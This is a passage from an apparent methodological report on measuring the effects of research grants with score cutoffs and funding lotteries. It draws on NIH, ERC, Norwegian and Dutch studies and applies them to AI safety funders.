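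The calculation requires the same two conditions as the complier effect in a lottery, plus a large enough jump in the chance of funding at the cutoff. If that chance rose by only 0.10, the same 12-point jump in the share would imply an effect of 120 points, which is impossible because a share can't change by more than 100 points.

Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used a fuzzy design because the NIH sometimes funded applications out of score order. They point out that the estimate stays unbiased even if staff picked those applications for merits that no evaluator can observe, because the design compares everyone just above the cutoff with everyone just below it, whether or not they were funded. Discretion after scoring does make the jump in funding at the cutoff smaller and the estimate less precise, but discretion in the scoring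 itself is a much more serious problem.

### Estimating the two limits

The evaluator first centres the scores by subtracting the cutoff from each one, which puts the cutoff at zero. Rounds with different cutoffs can then be analysed together. At the Long-Term Future Fund, an average of 2.3 becomes +0.3 under the earlier cutoff of 2.0 and −0.2 under the later one of 2.5. Where low scores are better, as at the NIH, the evaluator reverses the sign. Jacob and Lefgren centred scores on dozens of cutoffs across NIH institutes and years. With so many cutoffs, an unrelated change is unlikely to coincide with all of them.

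Next, the evaluator fits a straight line to the outcomes on each side and reads off each line's value at the cutoff. Suppose the safety share rises by 1 percentage point for each point of score, and applicants are evenly spread. Those within 10 points below the cutoff average 25%, and those within 10 points above average 47%. The raw difference is 22 points, but the lines' values at the cutoff are 30% and 42%, a difference of only 12 points. The other 10 points arise because people with higher scores do more safety research even without a grant.

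Applicants closer to the cutoff usually get more weight. With the common triangular weights and a limit of 10 points, someone 1 point from the cutoff has a weight of 0.9 and someone 9 points away has 0.1. Older studies often fitted elaborate curves to all the data instead. Cattaneo and colleagues advise against this because these curves tend to fit worst at the ends of the data, and the data on each side end at the cutoff.

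The most important choice is the *bandwidth*, which is how far from the cutoff to include applicants. A narrow bandwidth leaves few applicants and makes the estimate noisy, but a straight line may fit poorly over a wide one if the relationship between score and outcome is curved. Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, illustrate this second problem with wage data on 170,693 employed American men. They pretended that a treatment began at age 40, where wages in fact change smoothly. Lines fitted within five years of 40 gave a false wage loss of about 1%, which grew to about 13% when the lines were fitted to every age from 16 to 64.

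Software usually picks the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, which is its squared bias plus its variance. For straight-line fits, this bandwidth is proportional to *n*^(−1/5), where *n* is the number of applicants. All else being equal, a funder with 1/32 as many applicants as another would therefore use a bandwidth twice as wide, with 1/16 as many applicants inside it. Its estimate would have more bias because the bandwidth is wider, and more noise because fewer applicants fall within it.

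That bandwidth allows some bias in order to reduce noise, and a conventional confidence interval doesn't account for the bias. A *robust* interval uses the curvature of the data to estimate the bias, shifts to correct for it, and widens because the correction is uncertain. In US Senate elections between 1914 and 2010, Cattaneo and colleagues estimate that barely winning a seat raised the Democratic Party's vote share in the next election for that seat by 7.4 points. The conventional 95% interval runs from 4.6 to 10.3 points, and the robust one from 4.1 to 10.9.

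### Treating a narrow window as randomised

The alternative, which goes back to Thistlethwaite and Campbell, is to treat the few applicants closest to the cutoff as if a lottery had decided who was above it. The evaluator then compares the two groups' averages without fitting any lines. This requires a stronger assumption than continuity, because the score must have no relationship with research direction among these applicants.

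Even if chance decides which applicants land just above the cutoff, a difference in their outcomes may partly reflect reactions to rejection rather than the effect of the money. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of students who fail an exam by a point or two and lose heart. Their later grades could suffer even if chance had decided their marks. Rejection might affect researchers too, and not always badly. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found that narrowly rejected NIH applicants who persisted later wrote more influential papers than narrow winners. A funder can fairly count such reactions as part of the effect of its decision, but not as an effect of the money.

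The window allows an exact test with very few people. For example, suppose it contains five applicants. The three funded ones have safety shares of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the two rejected ones have 30% and 20%. If the grant affected nobody, each person would have had the same share either way, so the evaluator can recalculate the difference between the two groups' averages for every possible choice of three winners out of five. There are ten choices, and only the real one gives a difference as large as the 38 points observed. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the grant had no effect, is 1 in 10. No result from five people split this way could reach the usual threshold of 1 in 20. With 15 people on each side, there are more than 155 million possible choices, so software tests a random sample of them.

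Running both analyses is a useful check. Cattaneo and colleagues did so for a Colombian student subsidy with an eligibility cutoff. Using fitted lines and about 8,000 students, they estimated that the subsidy raised university enrolment by 43 percentage points. In a narrow window of 119 students, enrolment jumped by 17.1 points and receipt of the subsidy by 57.1 points, so the estimated effect was 0.171 / 0.571, or 30 points. Both estimates are positive, but I wouldn't want to set a budget assuming either was exact.

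### Could a safety funder's reviewers move people across the line?

If reviewers know the cutoff and can put a favoured applicant just above it, applicants on the two sides are no longer alike. In a standard guide for economists, Lee and Lemieux discuss how the design's validity depends on people's incentives. A safety reviewer who has met an applicant and believes in the project has an incentive to score it generously.

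The usual check is a density test, which looks for a jump in the number of applicants at the cutoff. The economist Justin McCrary introduced it in 2008. Suppose 60 applicants scored just above the line and 30 just below. If each was equally likely to land on either side, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1 time in 500. With 12 above and 6 below, the ratio is the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1 time in 4, so the test would probably miss the problem in a small pool.

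McCrary's test also assumes that the distribution of scores is quite smooth on each side of the cutoff. *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (2026) proposes a test with weaker assumptions that uses the gaps between neighbouring scores, which are smaller where applicants are packed together. This test still can't detect manipulation that cancels out. If reviewers lift five applicants they like over the cutoff and push five others below it, the number on each side looks normal even though the groups differ.

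The test is nearly useless for a funder that ranks its applicants. If each rank has one applicant, ranks 51 to 60 will contain as many applicants as ranks 61 to 70, no matter how much the reviewers manipulated the ranking. *Varying reference-point salience* (2025), a study of athletes with a cutoff between ranks 30 and 31, notes that relative ranks make uneven bunching unlikely.

A balance check can detect some problems that the density test misses. The evaluator repeats the analysis with an outcome from before the decision, such as the applicant's earlier safety share. The grant cannot have changed that outcome, so a jump at the cutoff means the groups already differed. Jacob and Lefgren did this with earlier publications. For career changers with no papers, the evaluator could use previous jobs or training. In a fuzzy design, the check has to compare everyone above the cutoff with everyone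 below it, because comparing people who got the grant with people who didn't reintroduces selection bias.

Balance checks need some judgement. When Cattaneo and colleagues examined a Canadian university's rule for putting students on academic probation, one of five background traits differed at the cutoff with a p-value of 0.001, but the estimated gap was only 0.08 credits, compared with an average of 4.43. Checks on past records also can't rule out a difference in applicants' plans. For example, a reviewer may have raised a score because the applicant mentioned that they were leaving their job to work on safety.

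This premise is hard to defend for the Long-Term Future Fund, because its managers scored applications with the cutoff in mind. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff may therefore differ in whatever convinced the manager. The NIH's procedure was better because, as Jacob and Lefgren explain, several reviewers scored each application and nobody knew the cutoff until all the scores were in.

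### Other changes at the line, and how the funder drew it

Even with a clean score, the estimate can be wrong if something besides the grant starts at the same cutoff. For example, applicants who make the Alignment Project's shortlist get a month of expert advice as well as a chance of funding. Dividing the jump in research direction by the jump in funding would attribute any effect of the advice to the grant. Other funders may also treat an award as an endorsement and make their own offers.

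If successful applicants receive anything besides money, none of the statistical tests would reveal it, because applicants just above and just below the cutoff are still alike beforehand. The evaluator has to ask staff what else successful applicants receive, and then either estimate the effect of the whole package or find a cutoff where only the money changes.

How the funder chooses the cutoff also matters. It is fine for a budget to determine the cutoff after the scores are in, but not for a panel to pick it after looking at the names. Suppose the money runs out after the 60th application, and the panel finds another £400,000 because it wants to fund the researcher in 61st place. The lowest-ranked winner then got in for a personal reason, and a density test won't detect this because no score has changed. A subtler problem arises when a panel puts the cutoff at a "natural break" in quality,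 because that is where neighbouring applicants differ most.

The evaluator can work out where the cutoff would have fallen based on the budget and scores alone. Jacob and Lefgren did something similar, using the score of the last application that would have won if the NIH had funded strictly in order of score. They had no record of how much unfunded applicants had asked for, so they could not recreate the budget exactly. Repeating the analysis without the few applicants closest to the cutoff also helps show whether one or two special cases produced the result. Neither step can show that a panel with several reasonable cutoffs chose one without regard to who would be funded.

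Placebo cutoffs test whether the method finds jumps where there are none. The evaluator pretends the cutoff was 60 and looks for a jump in the safety share among rejected applicants only, then does the same at 80 among funded applicants only. If a 12-point jump also appears at 60, the one at 70 may be the result of curvature or chance. One significant result among many placebo cutoffs is not a serious problem, because with ten independent cutoffs there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. In a small pool, finding no placebo jumps is not very reassuring either, because the confidence intervals are so wide that almost no jump would be significant. A placebo test at 60 also can't detect whether reviewers moved people across the cutoff at 70.

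### Coarse scores

So far we have assumed that some applicants score very close to the cutoff. But if a single reviewer gives each application a whole number from 1 to 5, and the funder accepts 4s and 5s, the best rejected applicants score a full point below the lowest-scoring accepted ones.

Adding applicants does not solve this. When many people share a score, each distinct score counts as roughly one observation in fitting the lines. Cattaneo and colleagues count 40,582 students in the Canadian probation data but only 429 distinct grade averages, and they treat the sample size as 429. By the same reasoning, a thousand applicants scored on a five-point scale are more like five observations.

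Suppose rejected applicants who scored 2 have an average safety share of 18%, those who scored 3 have 26%, and funded applicants who scored 4 have 46%. No unfunded applicant scored 4, so the evaluator has to estimate what the 4s would have done without the grant. Extending the line through the averages for 2 and 3 gives 34%, which implies an effect of 12 points. But if commitment to safety rises steeply among the better applicants, the right figure might be 42% and the effect only 4 points. Kolesár and Rothe point out that if the average outcome can vary arbitrarily between the two scores nearest the cutoff, no method can be both valid and informative, however large the sample.

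The way out is to limit how sharply the relationship can bend. Kolesár and Rothe suggest setting a maximum curvature, *K*, and give a rule of thumb for choosing it. If the average safety share never strays more than *S* from a straight line drawn between the two ends of any one-point stretch of the scale, then *K* = 8*S*. An evaluator who allows 1 percentage point would set *K* at 8 points. Extending the line from 2 and 3 to 4 can then be wrong by up to

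$$|\mu(4)-2\mu(3)+\mu(2)|\le K\times 1^2=8\text{ points}$$

where *μ*(*x*) is the average share that unfunded applicants with score *x* would have. The effect is somewhere between 4 and 20 points before any allowance for chance. That is a lot of uncertainty from a curve that never bends more than 1 point away from straight over a one-point stretch.

If the scores came in tenths, the evaluator could extend the line from 3.8 and 3.9 to 4.0. The same limit on curvature would then allow an error of at most 0.08 points, a hundredth as much. (A real analysis would use more than two scores, to reduce noise.)

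The data can show that a chosen *K* is too low but not that it is high enough, so Kolesár and Rothe recommend reporting results for a range of values. They call the resulting intervals "honest" because they allow for the largest bias possible under the chosen *K*. Their other method assumes that the fitted line's error at the cutoff is no larger than its largest error at the observed scores on the same side. It needs many applicants at every score, so few safety funders could use it.

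Grouping applicants by score when calculating the standard error, a technique called clustering, makes matters worse. Many economists do this hoping to allow for a line that doesn't fit. When Kolesár and Rothe tried it on samples from their wage data, using small and moderate bandwidths, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so as little as 58% of the time. Intervals calculated without clustering did much better in the same samples.

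*Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) shows that, in fuzzy designs, the usual interval for the ratio relies on a condition that discrete scores violate, and proposes intervals that allow for the bias directly. The density test also needs changes when scores are discrete. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) describes an existing version, by Frandsen, that counts applicants at the scores around the cutoff.

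Even then, a spike can be hard to interpret. In the Canadian data, 208 students had a grade average exactly at the cutoff, which was just enough to escape probation, compared with 65 and 67 students at the averages a hundredth of a point to either side. Kind teachers could have caused the spike, but it could also have occurred because some averages are more common than others.

Treating grants as randomly assigned among applicants with scores nearest the cutoff avoids the need to fit a line, and *The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) notes that this approach works with discrete scores. But on the five-point scale, it assumes that applicants who got a 3 are like those who got a 4, even though a reviewer judged them to be worse. The estimated effect would be the full 20-point gap between the two groups. The assumption is much easier to believe for applicants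 who scored 3.9 and 4.0.

More reviewers and finer scales both allow closer comparisons around the cutoff, because the average score can take more values. The average of three whole-number scores from 1 to 5 can take 13 values. NIH reviewers in Jacob and Lefgren's study scored from 1 to 5 to one decimal place, and an average of ten such scores can take 401. Asking a lone reviewer for decimals helps less, because people tend to round. If a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund scored alone and used only half points, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 2.9 would have had the same effect as raising it to 3. The closest comparison would then have been between applicants who scored 2.5 and those who scored 3.

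## Cutoff studies at the NIH and other funders, and what discretion does to them

For decades, most NIH institutes funded applications roughly in order of score, which makes the agency the best-studied case of a score cutoff. Jacob and Lefgren started with every application between 1980 and 2000 for two kinds of award. Standard research grants (R01s) pay for a specific project and averaged $1.7 million in their sample. Postdoctoral fellowships (F32s) give up to three years of support to people who have just finished their training. The fellowships are closer to what many safety funders offer, because they are often a young researcher's main or only source of money.

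### Twenty years of NIH applications

After centring the scores, Jacob and Lefgren pooled all the contests for each kind of award. They left out applicants with common surnames, whose papers they could not reliably identify, and 18,832 research grant applications that reviewers had thought too weak to score. They also dropped 5,089 research grant applications from institutes and years in which more than 10% of decisions did not follow the scores. After these and some smaller exclusions, 54,742 applications for research grants and 13,462 for fellowships were left.

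Some of the remaining decisions departed from the scores. An institute's director could fund an application out of order because it suited the institute's mission, or pass over one because many others covered the same topic. Institutes sometimes chose an application on its last permitted attempt over a new one that could be resubmitted. Some fellowship winners turned the money down to take a job.

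| | Research grants | Fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the cutoff but received an award | 8% | 7% |
| Made the cutoff but received no award | 4% | 26% |
| Average publications over five years without an award | About 14 | 4.6 |
| Extra publications, estimated from the cutoff | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Extra publications, estimated by ordinary regression | 1.18 | 0.67 |

In the published version of *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) again reported that a fellowship led to nearly one extra paper over five years, an increase of about 20%. Research grants also led to about one extra paper, but this was an increase of only about 7% because these applicants already published so much. The research grant estimate is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval from the cutoff runs from −1.07 to 2.77 papers.

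In the balance check for research grants, winners at the cutoff had published 5.5 fewer papers than comparable losers in the ten years before they applied. Across all 24 background measures the differences were consistent with chance (p = 0.17), and the main estimates adjust for earlier publications. Still, Jacob and Lefgren concluded that the cutoff estimate might be too low. They thought the ordinary regression estimate was probably too high, because it can't adjust for everything that makes a winner productive. They therefore treated the two estimates as likely bounds on the true effect.

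Resubmission also changes what the research grant estimate means. Of the applicants who missed the cutoff, 24% eventually won a grant for the same project, usually after revising it in response to the reviewers. The estimate describes only compliers, who after a first rejection would either revise and lose again or give up, perhaps because they had other money or because the reviewers had found a flaw they couldn't fix. It leaves out people who would win on a later attempt. Jacob and Lefgren expected the effect on compliers to be somewhat smaller than on everyone near the cutoff. A study of any safety fund that lets people reapply will have the same problem.

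Jacob and Lefgren also measured research direction. For each institute, they calculated what share of its grant holders' articles appeared in each journal. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, for example, published 4.9% of the articles by grant holders of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They averaged these shares over each applicant's papers. Applicants who moved into the journals where the institute's grant holders published most therefore got a higher score.

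By this measure, a fellowship moved people about 7% closer to the institute's field, but the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In years six to ten the shift was between 10% and 20%, and it was significant only in the ordinary regression. So the largest cutoff study of research grants does not settle whether grants change research direction. Its measure would also work badly for AI safety, because machine-learning researchers often publish safety papers at the same conferences as their other work. A researcher could move entirely from computer vision to safety with hardly any change in score.

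### Winning early and staying in the competition

Later studies looked at careers. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme for recent PhD graduates. The "Matthew effect" is the idea that early success brings further success regardless of talent. The programme suits a cutoff study unusually well because every winner scored higher than every loser in the same contest. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each contest with the two highest-ranked losers.

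About 26% of the narrow winners later won the same funder's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in research money than the losers, not counting the original €250,000 grant. Ten to sixteen years after the contest, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. But Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications or citations.

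Part of the gap arose because fewer narrow losers competed again. Only 40% of them applied for the mid-career grant, against 59% of narrow winners, and most of those who didn't apply had not left academia or the country. These figures imply that about 25% of the losers who applied succeeded, compared with 44% of the winners who applied. If winners had applied at their actual rate but succeeded at the losers' rate, about 15% of them would have won the grant, so their higher application rate explains about 5 of the 16 points. It explains about 8 points if the extra applicants succeeded at the winners' rate.

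The NIH evidence on later funding is mixed. Jacob and Lefgren found no sign that a fellowship brought people more NIH money six to ten years later. But *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, which covers applicants from 1996 to 2008, reports that a fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points.

RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* summarises the broadest check, an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes at six funders. Early winners were again more likely to win later grants, mainly because they applied more often. However, most of the raw gap was due to selection. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers won a later grant. Among those closest to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due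 to chance. The Dutch result is therefore probably near the top of the range.

These results are another reason for a safety funder to measure whether people stay in the field, since a grant could keep someone working on safety for a decade without increasing the number of papers they publish. None of these career studies tested whether grants keep people on one topic. They measured whether people stayed in academic science, which is a much broader outcome.

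### Counting only the people who come back

Wang and colleagues studied junior scientists who applied for NIH research grants between 1990 and 2005, and defined a hit as a paper among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by narrow losers were hits, compared with 13.3% for narrow winners. This comparison covers only scientists who later applied for or received NIH money, and a narrow loss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points.

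That restriction can make failure look beneficial when it isn't. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, and the grant has no effect on the quality of anyone's work. In each group, the next few years go well for 50 people, who have a hit rate of 20%, and less well for the other 50, who have a hit rate of 10%. Everyone publishes the same number of papers, so both groups average 15%.

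Now suppose 30 winners of each type apply again. The losers have more need of money but less confidence, so 40 of those whose work went well apply again and only 10 of the others do. The winners who reapply still average 15%. The losers who reapply average

$$\frac{40\times 20\%+10\times 10\%}{50}=18\%$$

An evaluator who looked only at people who reapplied would conclude that rejection had raised the hit rate by 3 points, about the size of the gap Wang and colleagues found. Whether people reapply depends on both the earlier result and how their work is going, so selecting those who reapplied creates a link between the two. Statisticians call this *collider bias*.

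Wang and colleagues tried to correct for the possibility that weaker scientists had dropped out of the losing group. They removed the winners with the fewest hits until the same proportion of each group remained, and the losers were still ahead. In the example above, the same correction would remove 10 of the winners whose work went less well and raise the winners' average to 16%. A false gap of 2 points would remain, because too few of the strongest winners applied again. The losers and winners who stayed also had similar records before the decision, but comparing those records can't detect selection on what happened afterwards.

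RoRI found the same advantage among narrow losers who reapplied but attributed it to this kind of selection, and found little robust evidence for it across funders. When the comparison included all the papers that narrow winners and losers wrote after the first decision, whether or not they reapplied, there was no clear difference in citations. Wang and colleagues' one good reply is that their result held when they defined staying as continuing to publish. That definition avoids selecting on reapplication but still leaves out people who stopped publishing. The case that rejection improves scientists' work is weak, but the data don't rule out such an effect.

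Wang and colleagues also tested whether losers did better because they changed research direction. This did not explain the gap, although they found hints that losers moved towards fashionable topics.

The same mistake would be worse in a study of safety grants. A rejected applicant who goes back to computer vision has no reason to apply to a safety fund again, so nearly all rejected applicants who reapply will still be interested in safety. An evaluator who followed only reapplicants could wrongly conclude that rejection helps keep researchers in the field.

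### A strict ranking in Europe and a loose one in Norway

The European Research Council (ERC) runs Europe's largest competitive grant scheme, and its panels follow their rankings closely. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,777 applications from 2007 to 2013 that reached the final stage. The chance of funding went from zero to one at the cutoff. Up to nine years later, narrow winners had not published more or better-cited work than narrow losers, except among early-career physicists. Narrow winners acknowledged more EU grants in their papers, but about the same number of grants overall.

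The confidence intervals in this study are wide. When Ghirelli and colleagues checked the earlier records of senior applicants, they found that winners had about 20 fewer papers than losers at the cutoff, with a standard error of 15. That difference is not statistically significant, but with a standard error that large, a gap of nearly 30 papers would not have been either. A density test also found no manipulation, but such a test is not very informative when the score is a rank.

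Ghirelli and colleagues also removed 720 rejected applications from people who won an ERC grant on another attempt, because they wanted a comparison group without ERC money. That left only rejected applicants who never won an ERC grant, which probably makes the grant look more effective than it was. The exclusion is therefore unlikely to explain why they found so little effect at the cutoff.

They did find gains in several fields when they compared changes over time in a wider group of winners and losers, and the gains seemed to come from the top-ranked winners. The cutoff result only concerns people near the cutoff, so the two findings are compatible. The wider comparison, however, depends on the stronger assumption that winners and losers would otherwise have followed parallel paths.

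Norway's research council resembles a safety funder more closely. A panel of reviewers grades the applications, and a board that includes none of the reviewers decides what to fund. The board mostly follows the panel's ranking but sometimes departs from it. Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, had to infer the cutoffs because their data did not fully identify which panel assessed each application. For each programme and year, they set the cutoff at the grade that 85% of funded applications met or exceeded, so that a few awards made out of order would not lower it.

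Crossing this inferred line raised the chance of funding by only about 23 percentage points. In Adda and colleagues' preferred analysis, a grant added 5.1 articles over three years, compared with an average of 9.1 for unfunded applications. But when they allowed for differences between application years, the estimate fell to 1.2 articles, with a standard error of 1.9. Because the jump in the chance of funding is so small, the fuzzy calculation multiplies any stray difference at the cutoff by more than four, so a one-article difference between people who applied in different years would look like an effect of more than four articles. Norwegian grants may well have large effects, since researchers there have few other funders, but the chance of funding changes too little at this cutoff to establish that.

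### Applicants whom staff skip or reach for

Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, argue that this kind of problem is common enough to rule out cutoff studies of many grant programmes. They examined NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1996 to 2008, the programme that Jacob and Lefgren had studied over an earlier period, and interviewed staff at four NIH institutes and centres. Staff *skipped* some applicants with good scores and *reached for* others with worse scores.

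The skipped applicants turned out to be the better choices, as reviewers' scores predicted who would later win NIH research awards more accurately than staff discretion did. This is some evidence against overriding scores, although later NIH awards depend on the opinions of similar reviewers, and staff may have had another goal, such as supporting a neglected subject.

Ginther and Heggeness make two methodological objections. First, staff discretion rather than the score drives the final stage of the decision. Second, budgets are partly flexible, since staff move money between funding rounds, and sometimes between programmes, once they have seen how good the applications are.

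A fuzzy design deals with the first objection, provided that staff use their discretion only after the scores are in. Discretion was substantial in Jacob and Lefgren's fellowship data, and they kept the rounds where it was most common, though they had dropped such rounds for research grants. Even so, making the cutoff raised the chance of a fellowship by 34 percentage points after they allowed for the score itself. With more than 13,000 applications, that is enough to make the cutoff usable.

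The objection about budgets is harder to answer. Jacob and Lefgren's recalculated cutoffs depend on the number of awards, which already reflects staff preferences if staff found extra money for applicants they admired. Two such applicants matter little in a round with several hundred applications, but in a round with forty they could be a fifth of everyone near the cutoff.

Practice also varied between institutes. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) funded most applications on topics researchers chose themselves in strict score order until it reached its payline, according to NIAID's *Questions and Answers Table of Contents*. So Ginther and Heggeness's warning fits some programmes much better than others. They note that staff have more influence over small awards such as fellowships than over large research grants, which is a problem for safety funders because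 most of their grants are small.

An evaluator who keeps only the rounds in which staff followed the scores can introduce a new bias. Suppose that in every round, staff have one favourite near the line, who lands above or below it by chance. Staff override the scores only when the favourite lands below, and the evaluator then drops the round. In the rounds that remain, the favourite is always above the line, so the two sides are no longer alike. Jacob and Lefgren's 10% rule carries less of this risk because one override in a hundred decisions would not exclude a round, though in a small pool it could. It is safer to keep all the rounds and accept a smaller jump, or to select rounds by a written rule that staff had to follow.

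### The end of paylines

According to Virginia Tech's *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines*, the NIH announced in 2025 that from January 2026 it would move away from using and publishing paylines as the main cutoff for funding. Those paylines had made its data useful for cutoff studies. A strong score will still help, but applicants can no longer predict a decision by comparing their score with a published line.

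Some applications that the NIH may fund no longer have a score. NIH's *My Application Was Scored as "Competitive But Not Discussed" During Review* (2026) explains that programme staff may recommend applications from the middle of the range that reviewers neither discussed nor scored. Their reasons can include the institute's priorities, the balance of its portfolio and the money available. When Jacob and Lefgren dropped unscored applications, they could assume these were the weakest and far from the funding line. An evaluator who did the same with applications from 2026 might drop some winners that staff had picked for reasons other than a score. The older records are still good for cutoff studies, but future NIH rounds will be much harder to use.

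### Letting a board overrule the scores

Safety funders' boards tend to behave more like Norway's than like NIAID's. The Alignment Project's funders, for instance, can depart from the panel's scores. The effect of such overrides on a cutoff study depends on where they fall as well as how many there are.

Suppose the project's reviewers had ranked all 101 shortlisted applications, and the board had rejected 8 of the top 60 and funded 8 from lower down instead. The ranking would still have predicted 85 of the 101 decisions, but the cutoff could be much less sharp than that suggests, because boards mostly argue about borderline cases. If all 16 overrides were among the 20 applications just above the line and the 20 just below it, the chance of funding would be 12 in 20 above and 8 in 20 below. The jump would be only 20 percentage points, so the fuzzy calculation would multiply every random difference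 between the two groups by five.

The board could choose the same number of grants itself and do much less damage to the study if it could add applications but not skip any. The 52 highest-ranked applications would be funded automatically, and the board would pick any 8 of the remaining 49. Even if it took all 8 from the 20 just below the line, the chance of funding there would be 40%, compared with 100% just above. The jump would be 60 percentage points, and the multiplier would fall from 5 to 1.7.

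A safety funder may be reluctant to give up its veto, since a proposal can score well and still risk making AI systems more dangerous. It can keep the veto by using it before reviewers score the proposals, because a veto at that stage doesn't create a difference between proposals just above the cutoff and those just below it. Balancing the portfolio is harder, because a board can't know before scoring whether its top ten proposals will all be about the same topic. It could give each topic its own budget, ranking and cutoff. Each competition would then be very small, but an evaluator could centre the scores on each cutoff and pool them, as Jacob and Lefgren did with the NIH institutes.

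## Funding lotteries as experiments

A funder whose board argues over borderline proposals can choose between them at random. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers judge which proposals deserve money, and a random draw picks the winners from some or all of them. An evaluator can then compare winners with losers directly, without fitting a line or choosing a bandwidth. The comparison covers only the applicants in the draw, and that group differs greatly from funder to funder.

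### Who enters the draw

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, draws lots only to break ties. It first tried this in 2019, on fellowships that send recent PhD graduates abroad for up to two years. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues report in *Research funder's handbook* that panels assessed 296 applications over two rounds and sent 12 to the draw, where eight won. Staff sealed the application numbers in opaque capsules, and a panel member picked capsules from a bowl on camera.

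A draw like this can estimate a fellowship's effect on applicants whom reviewers couldn't separate at the funding line, roughly the same people a cutoff study covers. With only four losers, it can't yet estimate much. The SNSF plans to follow careers and compare funded applicants with those who lost a draw. The funded group should include only fellows who won a draw, because adding those the panels chose on merit would reintroduce selection bias.

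Other funders let reviewers pick their favourites first and then draw at random from the rest. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) does this in its 1000 Ideas Programme, which gives up to €150,000 for risky early-stage research. The first call attracted 401 applications. A jury judged 43 of them worth funding and chose 12, and the fund's board drew another 12 at random from the remaining 31. The 12 winners and 19 losers of that draw form a small randomised experiment on proposals the jury considered worth funding but did not choose. The experiment can't measure the grants' effect on the jury's favourites, because all of those were funded. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has used the same general approach.

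The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder independent of the carmaker, ran an unusual funding lottery from 2017 to 2020. Each year a jury identified between 45 and 85 fundable proposals and usually chose 15 to 20 of them. Staff and jurors then drew an equal number from a bingo drum. The drum held every fundable proposal, including those the jury had chosen, and if one of those came up, they did not draw a replacement.

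If the jury chooses 15 of 60 fundable proposals and a lottery draws 15 from the same 60, about four of the drawn proposals would duplicate the jury's choices. An evaluator could estimate the effect of a grant only for the 45 proposals the jury didn't choose, since the jury's choices would be funded whatever the result of the draw. But the 15 drawn proposals are a random sample of everything the jury thought fundable, so an evaluator could compare the jury's choices with a random selection.

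The widest draws include every fundable proposal. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. Three reviewers judge whether each proposal is viable and could transform its field, but they don't score it. The council then funds the proposals that pass in random order until the money runs out. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a similar process for its small research grants since 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% of applications pass the quality threshold. In a round with 1,100 applications, about 660 would enter the draw.

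A lottery among all applicants whom reviewers considered fundable estimates the effect of a grant on that whole group, including people a panel would have ranked first. This is the most informative design for a safety funder that wants to evaluate a whole programme and not just the grants near the funding cutoff. It is also the hardest to accept, because some of the best proposals go unfunded.

虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article on funding lotteries, describes a Hamburg foundation for innovation in universities that draws lots before review to decide who may submit a full application. Women's share of its awards rose from 38% to about 47%, and the estimated cost of reviewing fell by about 68%. Because the draw randomises who is invited to write a full proposal, it could help measure the application effect.

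### Why a draw removes selection bias

Reviewers cause selection bias by choosing applicants who seem committed. A random number is unrelated to an applicant's commitment or any other trait. Among entrants with the same odds, winners and losers therefore have the same average *Y*(0) over repeated draws. Traits that nobody recorded, such as a private plan to leave an industry job for safety work, are also balanced on average.

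A single draw can still produce lopsided results by chance. The UK's environmental science funder, NERC (2025), examined whether a partial lottery had reduced bias against women, disabled applicants and ethnic minorities. Awards looked slightly less biased than under the earlier schemes, but the difference depended heavily on which applicants happened to be drawn. Confidence intervals account for this chance variation.

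Rerunning a lottery until the result looks better is a poor remedy for a draw that favours one group by chance. In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram describe a partial lottery at the University of Leeds for projects to improve research culture. Six proposals met all the criteria and were funded outright. Six more missed one criterion and entered a draw for a single grant. The organisers had allowed themselves to rerun the draw if chance favoured a privileged group, but they didn't need to.

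Rerunning the draw would have changed the odds. Suppose professors led four of the six proposals, and the organisers would draw once more if a professor won. Each professor's chance would fall from 17% to 11%, and each of the other two entrants' chances would rise to 28%. An evaluator can correct for this if the organisers wrote the rule down beforehand, but not if they decided after seeing the winner, because the odds would then be unknown.

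### When entrants have different odds

Suppose a safety fund has ten grants for theoretical work and ten for empirical work, and holds a separate draw for each type. Thirty theorists and 15 empirical researchers enter. Without a grant, the theorists would devote 60% of their papers to safety and the empirical researchers 20%. A grant raises that share by 10 percentage points in both groups.

| | Theory | Empirical |
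|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 30 | 15 |
| Winners | 10 | 10 |
| Odds of winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Winners' average safety share | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Losers' average safety share | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An evaluator who pools everyone gets

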